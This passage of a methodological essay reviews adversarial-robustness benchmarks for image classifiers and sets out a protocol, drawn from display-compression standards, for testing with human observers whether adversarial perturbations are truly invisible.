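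| Benchmark | Result it reports | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | success rate of the attacks | one fixed L∞ or L2 limit |
| ARES | success rate of the attacks | a range of limits |
| RobustVision | median L2 distance at which attacks succeed | none |
| ADBD | L∞ distance at which one attack succeeds | none |
| RoBIC | L2 distance at which accuracy halves | none |

RoBIC's measure, the half-distortion, expresses the perturbation as the root mean square of the changes to all values, in steps of the 0–255 scale. If every value moves by 3 steps, the distortion is 3. Maho and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly exponentially as the distortion D grows:

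accuracy(D) = accuracy(0) × 2^(−D/H),

where H is the half-distortion. They also round the altered values to whole steps, so that the result is an image that somebody could save and look at.

For an ordinary ResNet-50, a common network for classifying photographs, H was 0.10 when the attacker had full access. An attacker can produce that much distortion by changing about 1% of the values in the picture by one step each. Participants in detection experiments rarely reported one-step changes even when they affected far more of the picture, so an attacker can almost certainly halve this network's accuracy without anyone seeing a difference, which puts a low upper limit on its robustness to invisible changes.

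A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images had an H of 2.56, which is much harder to interpret. If the changes are spread evenly, they fall between the 2 steps that people usually miss and the 4 steps that they sometimes notice. A distance can still be compared with new evidence on human thresholds after the experiment, whereas a success rate at 8/255 doesn't show how well the classifier would do at 2 steps.

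RoBIC still measures distance with L2. Maho and colleagues argue that L2 remains a good indicator of quality for adversarial perturbations because, like invisible watermarks, they are faint and spread over the whole image. They accept that a perceptual measure would be better but prefer L2 because it is simpler to interpret. Their argument is reasonable for noise from a standard attack, but not for a coloured box or a recoloured wall.

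A certificate provides a lower bound on R(B), but Croce and colleagues note that certified figures often greatly underestimate robustness, particularly for networks not trained for certification. Training for certification has also lowered accuracy. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 table, a network from a paper on verifiable training has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%, compared with 92.23% and 66.56% for the leader. Even a perfect certificate covers only B. Song and colleagues generated digits that fooled classifiers whose guarantees against small perturbations were still valid.

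Researchers who test against attacks beyond a norm budget have to choose some other limit. Laidlaw and colleagues were unusual in checking their LPIPS limit with human viewers. In 2021, Croce and colleagues listed future additions to RobustBench, including attacks that change only a few pixels, combinations of several norms and perturbations that a classifier has not met in training. Combining norms enlarges B, the set of allowed changes, so that it includes more invisible changes but also more visible ones. Robust accuracy then becomes a more plausible lower bound on accuracy under invisible changes, but a less plausible upper bound.

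### The case for the figure without invisibility

The maintainers can defend their leaderboard without claiming that the changes are invisible. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". On this view, a classifier that changes its answer when the object in the picture has not changed is unreliable, whether or not people can see the noise, but a classifier that passes the test may still be unreliable.

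This argument is strong for most leaderboard scores. A classifier with 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 gets more than half the perturbed pictures wrong, too many for unclear pictures to explain. But the test is "necessary" only if the original label is still correct, and Bartoldson and colleagues show that this isn't always true at 8/255. The argument weakens as scores approach the level at which people also disagree with the label. The leading score of 73.71% is still well short of their estimate for people.

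The RobustBench maintainers also value norm-bounded robustness for its side effects. Their FAQ lists benefits for transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task), interpretability, accuracy on ordinary images and the stability of training image generators. None of these depends on the perturbations being invisible to people.

If robustness at 8/255 also brought robustness to other changes, a leaderboard score might still indicate how a classifier handles invisible changes outside the budget. The evidence from common corruptions is mixed. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 classifiers with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images. These are some of the accuracies they list:

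| Classifier | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Corrupted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.46% | 38.12% |
| Strong L∞ entry | 82.82% | 34.60% |
| Best entry developed for corruptions | 92.17% | 51.61% |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the L∞ network beat the ordinary one by about 9 points, although a network trained for corruptions did much better than either. On corrupted ImageNet images, the L∞ network did worse than the ordinary one, partly because it was less accurate on clean photographs (68.46% against 76.52%). These corruptions are mostly visible and nobody optimised them to fool a classifier, so they are only an indirect guide to invisible attacks.

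Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use, because real attacks can differ greatly from norm-bounded ones. They consider the norm-bounded threat model realistic in some applications where an attacker can submit a digital image directly, and cite attacks on ad blockers and copyright detectors. Even in those applications, an attacker could change pixel values by more than 8 steps.

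## What a sound test of invisibility would need

Engineers who compress images for screens, like researchers who attack classifiers, want to claim that nobody can see the changes they make to an image. They call compression "visually lossless" when viewers cannot see the loss. Two such compression methods now run in millions of display systems, and *Subjective Quality Assessment of VESA Display Stream Compression Codecs* (Allison and Wilcox, 2021) reports that extensive tests with viewers came before the rollout. The tests followed the international standard ISO/IEC 29170-2, *Evaluation procedure for nearly lossless coding* (2015), which relies on forced-choice tests. None of the six detection experiments on norm-bounded attacks used forced choice. Much of the protocol below comes from that standard, a similar one for audio, and SCOOTER.

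### State the claim before collecting data

The researcher should first write down which of the four claims the test addresses, and for which attack, budget, images, observers and viewing conditions. Otherwise, the researcher could find a claim to fit almost any result. For example, if people pick out the altered image 61% of the time, the claim about side-by-side discrimination fails, but the researcher could still call the attack imperceptible because everyone recognised the object.

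Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough. In a forced choice, people score 55% if they see the change in one trial out of ten and guess in the other nine, 60% if they see it in one out of five, and 75% if they see it in half. The researchers have to decide which of these scores would still count as "invisible" in the situation the paper describes. Fazlija and colleagues derived SCOOTER's margin from their first three studies and then applied it to the same three, so a closer result would have been open to doubt.

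The number of participants and the rules for excluding people belong in the same document. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), an International Telecommunication Union standard also known as BS.1116, is less strict about the number of participants. It lets researchers analyse results as they arrive and stop once they reach adequate statistical significance. A researcher who checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result will declare invisibility too often, unless the analysis corrects for the repeated checks.

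### Draw the images at random

The test images should be a random sample of the attack's successes at the budget for which the paper reports its success rate, since failed attempts don't matter to an attacker. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier errs makes smaller changes to images that are easy to attack than to harder ones, so the sample should include both in their natural proportions. If the attacker would discard images with visible flaws, the researcher can sample from the rest, but should count the discarded images as failures in the success rate.

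A researcher should save every altered image as a file, check that the saved file still fools the classifier, and show people that file. Clean images need the same cropping, resizing and saving as the altered ones. Otherwise, observers might learn to recognise the effects of the processing instead of the perturbation.

The clean images should also show the same scenes as the altered ones. An attack may succeed mostly on cluttered photographs, and if the clean images come from the whole collection, people could score above chance by calling cluttered pictures altered. A simple remedy is to divide the sample into halves, A and B. Half of the participants see A altered and B clean, and the others see the reverse. Each picture then serves as its own control, and no participant sees both versions.

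Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, built two safeguards into software for a related experiment on large, visible changes that a classifier ignores. No participant sees the same picture at two perturbation strengths, and some participants see random noise with the same L2 norm as the attack. The noise condition separates the effect of the perturbation's size from that of its arrangement, so a test of visibility could use it to check whether the attack hides its changes any better than random noise does. Borji has so far run the human test on only five people.

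### Match the task to the claim

The 2015 standard offers two methods for side-by-side discrimination. In the first, the observer sees a marked original and two candidates and picks the candidate that looks more like the original. In the second, one side of the screen shows the original while the other switches several times a second between the original and the altered image. Any difference appears as a flicker in one spot, and the observer says which side flickers. The second method is more sensitive because the observer doesn't have to remember a detail while looking from one picture to the other.

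The flicker test may be too sensitive for some claims. Au, Allison and Wilcox (2025), in *Forced Choice Methods for Assessing Visual Fidelity*, call it rigorous but raise its heightened sensitivity as a possible problem. In Sudhama, Deas and colleagues (2017), *Subjective evaluation of image quality*, viewers were often less sensitive to the same compression flaws in a more realistic moving display. A perturbation that fails a flicker test may therefore still go unnoticed in ordinary viewing, though passing one is strong evidence of invisibility. The test is still a fair way to check whether people can tell two files apart when they have both, since anyone can flip between them in an image viewer.

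For single-image detection, the observer judges one picture at a time from a random mixture of altered and clean ones. The researcher reports hits and false alarms and calculates d′ from them. Confidence ratings are better than yes-or-no answers because they also record faint suspicions.

To test whether people notice perturbations unprompted, researchers must not tell them beforehand what is being tested. Participants could write captions for photographs, with no mention of tampering. Afterwards, the researcher asks whether anything about the pictures struck them, and only then whether any looked altered. A second group does the same with clean pictures, since some people will report something odd whatever they see. The test needs many people because each participant gives only one useful answer. If the true rate of such reports is 5% in both groups, the researcher needs about 59 people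 per group to show that the altered pictures add less than 10 percentage points to that rate, and about 235 to show that they add less than 5.

For label preservation, people name the object in altered and clean pictures, and the researcher compares the error rates.

### Fix the display, distance and time

Whether people can see faint noise depends on how large each pixel looks and how bright the screen is. The standard therefore sets the viewing distance by the number of pixels that fit into one degree of the observer's field of view. Under ISO/IEC's *Evaluation procedure parameters for nearly lossless coding of high dynamic range media* (2020), an amendment to the 2015 standard, the distance for ordinary displays is normally the one that gives 30 pixels per degree:

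distance = screen width / (pixels across the screen × tan(1°/30)).

On a monitor 60 cm wide with 2,560 pixels across, a viewer 40 cm away sees about 30 pixels per degree of visual angle. At 80 cm, each degree contains about 60 pixels, and fine noise is harder to see. If a researcher reports only that people looked at the images on a monitor, readers can't tell which of these conditions applied.

One image pixel should occupy one screen pixel, because software that resizes a picture averages away some of the noise. ISO/IEC's *Subjective quality assessment of high-fidelity images* (2026) recommends this for all its tests. The rule is awkward for CIFAR-10, because at 30 pixels per degree its 32-pixel images are only about one degree wide, roughly half the width of a thumb at arm's length. Few people would recognise the object at that size, so the researcher has to enlarge the image and should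 report by how much and with what method. Copying each pixel into a block keeps the noise sharp, while smooth interpolation blurs it.

The 2020 amendment limits viewing to 4 seconds for each pair of still images, or 10 seconds if the screen itself flickers distractingly. A short limit suits a flicker test, but the viewing time in an attack paper should depend on the paper's claim. Four seconds is generous for someone scrolling on a phone but far too short for an editor on a picture desk.

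### Choose, train and check the observers

The compression and audio standards call for people who are likely to notice flaws. ISO/IEC's 2026 standard favours observers aged 18 to 30, because eyesight tends to decline with age, and excludes anyone who helped to select the images. ITU accepts only expert listeners, because the test is meant to reveal problems that ordinary customers might discover over long exposure. Sharp-eyed observers are also suited to testing a claim that nobody will notice an attack, but a broad sample is better if the claim concerns the general public.

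Practice matters because people may miss a faint pattern until they are shown what to look for. Under the 2020 amendment, observers learn after each practice trial whether they were right, and repeat the trial until they are. ITU goes further for the most sensitive tests, where listeners hear all the material in advance and discuss the flaws with one another. ITU's approach suits claims about an inspector who sees the same attack every week, while SCOOTER's practice on hand-made alterations suits claims about a suspicious viewer who has never seen the attack.

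Control images show whether observers could have seen a faint change. The usual kind contains an obvious flaw, so it shows only that observers are paying some attention. A claim of invisibility needs controls that are harder to spot. In tests for the JPEG XS compression standard, McNally, Bruylants and colleagues used three obvious control images and three harder ones (*JPEG XS call for proposals subjective evaluations*, 2017). If people score 50% on an attack, but also 50% on random noise that earlier panels usually saw, their screens or their attention are a more likely explanation than the attack's subtlety.

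Researchers should exclude participants only for failing checks set in advance. In *Visually Lossless Compression of High Dynamic Range Images*, Sudhama, Cutone and colleagues (2018) recruited 176 people and excluded ten after vision tests and six for failing control trials. The ITU calls it "never justifiable" to drop people because their answers differ from the average, and in a test of invisibility those people may be the ones who can see the change.

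### How many trials

An equivalence test on forced-choice data asks whether the results rule out an accuracy as high as the margin, m. For a 5% risk of wrongly declaring invisibility and an 80% chance of success when people really are guessing, the number of independent trials is approximately

n = ((1.645 × √(m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × 0.5) / (m − 0.5))²,

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

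| Claim: accuracy is below | Equivalent d′ | Trials needed | Highest score that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.07 | about 3,860 | 50.7% |
| 55% | 0.18 | about 615 | 51.7% |
| 60% | 0.36 | about 150 | 53.4% |
| 75% | 0.95 | about 21 | 59.5% |

The number of trials needed rises steeply as the margin narrows, and rises further if people are slightly better than chance at detecting the change. If their true accuracy is 52%, showing that it is below 55% takes about 1,700 trials.

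A single-image test needs the same number of pictures as a forced choice with the same margin in d′. For a d′ of 0.18, that is about 615 altered and 615 clean images, viewed one at a time, if observers call about half of them altered. If observers are cautious and call only 10% altered, the test needs nearly twice as many.

Researchers can measure very small changes with fewer trials by exaggerating them. ISO/IEC's 2026 standard combines flicker with optional twofold enlargement and doubling of every pixel difference, which turns a 2-step change into a 4-step one. Researchers then run a smaller set of trials without these aids and use a statistical model to convert the results back to normal viewing. The committee designed this method for compression flaws and doesn't claim that it works for other distortions, so an attack paper would have to check the conversion for its own perturbations.

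### Repeated judgements by the same person or on the same image

The figures above are based on independent trials, as if each answer came from a new person looking at a new image, but real studies collect many answers from each person. Suppose 20 people make 31 judgements each, 620 in total, and one person in ten in the population always sees the change while the others always guess. The true average accuracy is 55%, so the test should put it below 55% no more than 5% of the time.

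If one person in ten can see a perturbation, a test with a panel of 20 people will still pass it about 20% of the time. The panel has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of including nobody who can see the change, in which case the perturbation will usually pass. It has a 27% chance of including exactly one such person, in which case the perturbation passes about a third of the time. More trials with the same 20 people cannot fix this, because the uncertainty comes from who is on the panel. The same problem arises with images. If the noise is visible only against a smooth sky, and one picture in ten has one, a study of 20 pictures may include none of them.

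A mixed-effects model deals with much of this by estimating how much people and images vary:

z(chance of a correct answer) = overall level + this person's deviation + this image's deviation.

If some people or images consistently score higher than others, the model widens the confidence interval around the overall level. SCOOTER uses such a model for its ratings. But the model cannot estimate the effect of sharp-eyed people if the panel includes none. A panel needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The usual version of the model also assumes that deviations from the overall level follow a bell curve, which fits badly if most people see nothing and a few see everything.

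The researcher should publish each person's score as well as the average. Sudhama and colleagues' 2018 study plots the best and worst observers beside the average for each condition. A high score alone doesn't show that a person can see the change, because it could be luck. If each person does eight trials, a guesser has a 3.5% chance of getting at least seven right, and there is a 30% chance that at least one of ten guessers will. Retesting high scorers on new images would quickly show which of them had been lucky.

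### How many images

An average accuracy near 50% does not put an upper limit on the share of images that are visibly altered. If none of 59 randomly chosen images is visibly altered, we can be 95% confident that the share is at most 5%, by the same calculation as for randomly chosen example figures. The same limit requires 93 images if one is visibly altered and 124 if two are.

This calculation assumes that the researcher knows which images are visibly altered, but finding out takes many judgements of each image. Suppose an image counts as visible if people would identify it at least 75% of the time, the usual threshold for a just noticeable difference. If people are only guessing, a test with about 21 of them has an 80% chance of ruling out visibility for one image. The chance of ruling it out for all 59 images is then practically zero (0.8^59). Raising that chance to 80% would take about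 72 people per image. The sample would also have to grow from 59 to 62 images, because each visible image has up to a 5% chance of passing the test by luck.

A study in which 72 people each judge 62 images once produces 4,464 trials. It can support claims about the average image, the share of images with visible perturbations, and individual observers. If a trial lasts about 15 seconds, each participant would need less than 20 minutes.

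### Pass marks in industrial practice

According to Sudhama and colleagues, the display standard 29170-2 recommends calling compression visually lossless only if no observer is right on more than 75% of trials. The Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA), the industry group behind the compression methods Sudhama's team tested, found this rule too sensitive to outliers. It adopted a rule that counts a condition as visibly flawed if the observers' average is above 75%, and as borderline if the average is lower but adding one standard deviation brings it to 75% or more.

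The two rules give different results for a panel in which one observer in ten always sees the change. That observer scores 100%, so the image fails the original rule. It passes VESA's because the average is 55% and the standard deviation about 15 points, which add up to 70%. A display manufacturer might accept this, since one viewer in ten noticing a slight flaw on a difficult test image is a minor complaint, but an attacker who has to get past ten inspectors could not.

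An image can pass either rule even if observers do better than guessing. If everyone scored 74%, for example, they would be seeing the change in almost half of the trials. ISO/IEC's 2026 standard likewise defines visually lossless quality as anything up to one just noticeable difference. M-Attack-V2's participants achieved a d′ of about 0.9 at 8 steps, which corresponds to 73% in a forced choice, so those images would narrowly pass a 75% limit on the average score. But the display standard applies the limit under much harsher conditions, with flicker, trained observers and a short viewing distance. An attack paper that uses the 75% limit must also test under those conditions.

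The JPEG XS tests show how researchers can adapt the standard. Five laboratories with 187 observers judged the same compressed images, and their results agreed closely. Observers who saw no flicker could answer "no decision" instead of guessing. McNally and colleagues counted this answer as half correct, which avoids the mistake in the face-protection study, where "both images are the same" was counted as wrong. An image passed if it scored above 0.5 at the lowest data rate or above 0.75 at the highest, which correspond to less than 75% and less than 62.5% correct in a forced choice. However, observers who faintly suspect a flicker can still answer "no decision".

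ITU's method for testing audio comes closest to a forced choice with a marked original. The listener can switch freely between a known reference, A, and two other sounds, B and C, which are the reference again and the processed sound in random order. The listener grades both against A from 5.0 (imperceptible) to 1.0 (very annoying). Someone who cannot hear the difference will sometimes mark down the hidden reference, so the researcher has a check on every grade. ITU says that 20 listeners are often enough under tight control, but that systems with almost no audible flaws need more. It also warns that the result is, in principle, valid only for the listeners who took part.

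Display engineers deliberately choose difficult test images. For the 2018 study, Sudhama and colleagues used error formulas and expert viewers to narrow about 10,000 candidates to 20 that would challenge the compression without being impossible. ISO/IEC's 2026 standard also recommends "challenge images" that represent the worst cases. Attack papers usually print their best-looking examples instead.

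### Cost and online samples

SCOOTER costs £215 per attack, including payments to people who fail the checks, or £4.30 for each of the 50 participants who complete the study. At that rate, a forced-choice study with 72 people would cost about £310. This is modest for one attack, but a paper that compares eight attacks at three perturbation budgets would need 24 studies, costing over £7,000. A researcher can reasonably test only the paper's own attack at its main perturbation budget and report only norms for the rest. Publishing the altered images would let other researchers test them later.

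Online samples are cheap, but researchers have little control over the conditions. ISO/IEC's 2026 standard allows them, although it notes that nobody can enforce viewing conditions. It tells researchers only to ask participants for a comfortable brightness, a dim room and a clean screen. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' screens varied in resolution, that the median age was 29 and that South Africans were overrepresented. Of the 128 people they invited to their first study, only 74 provided usable data. Seventeen failed the colour-vision test, although all had declared normal colour vision. The researchers suspect that carelessness caused some of the failures in these tests.

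Most of these weaknesses make changes harder to see. A dim laptop, a browser that shrinks the picture and a bored participant all push the score towards 50%. An online study that finds a change visible is therefore convincing, but a finding that it is invisible may be due to poor screens or inattentive participants. Faint control images and software that checks the window size and shows images pixel for pixel reduce this problem. A small laboratory study is better evidence than a large online one for the strictest claim, that people can't tell the images apart side by side under good conditions. An online study is more realistic for testing the claim that people scrolling at home won't notice the change.

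### The worst perturbation in a budget

Even a perfect experiment tests only the perturbations shown to participants, which are a tiny share of those within any usual perturbation budget. A critic could therefore say that a sound test of invisibility is impossible.

The objection applies only to claims that every perturbation within a budget is imperceptible. Most attack papers need to show only that the perturbations from their own attack are hard to see, and a random sample of the attack's images can support that.

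A researcher who wants to claim that every perturbation within a budget is invisible can look for the most visible one, just as defenders look for the most damaging one. Obvious candidates are a word written across a smooth area, a tint over the whole picture, and stripes of the width that people see best. The researcher could also use a model of human vision, such as the one in ColorVideoVDP, to search for the perturbation within the budget that the model rates as most visible. The claim is false if people can see any of these, and plausible if trained observers miss all of them in a flicker test. Somebody may still find a more visible pattern later, just as a stronger attack may lower a reported robust accuracy.

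### A reporting template and a wording guide

A researcher who has followed this protocol can report the result in one paragraph. The numbers in this example are invented.

> We tested whether people can tell our altered images from the originals when they see both. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. We drew 62 images at random from the 1,840 ImageNet validation images on which it succeeded. We recruited 98 people and excluded 15 who failed vision tests and 11 who failed control trials, under rules we had fixed in advance. After six practice trials with feedback, the remaining 72 each saw every altered image once, beside its clean version and below a marked original, and had to say which of the two differed from the original. They viewed the images pixel for pixel at 40 cm on a calibrated 60 cm monitor (30 pixels per degree), for up to 10 seconds. They were right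 on 50.8% of 4,464 trials. A mixed-effects model with terms for person and image gives a 90% confidence interval of 49.4% to 52.2%, below the 55% margin we had set in advance. Individual scores ranged from 35% to 65%, and people identified the most visible image 64% of the time. The same people identified faint control noise on 81% of trials. The images, answers and analysis code are public.

Many papers will still have no human test. They can describe what they did without the word "imperceptible":

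| What the researchers have | What they can write |
|---|---|
| A budget only | "The attack changes no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255." |
| Example figures | "We see no change in these ten randomly chosen examples at the size printed here." |
| An image-quality metric | "The altered images have an average SSIM of 0.96 with the originals; we did not test whether people can see the changes." |
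| Somebody else's experiment | "In an earlier study of a different attack with this budget, people often noticed the changes." |
| People who named the object | "People still recognised the object in 91% of the altered images." |
| A small test with no significant difference | "Twenty people scored 52%, but our data cannot rule out an accuracy of 60%." |
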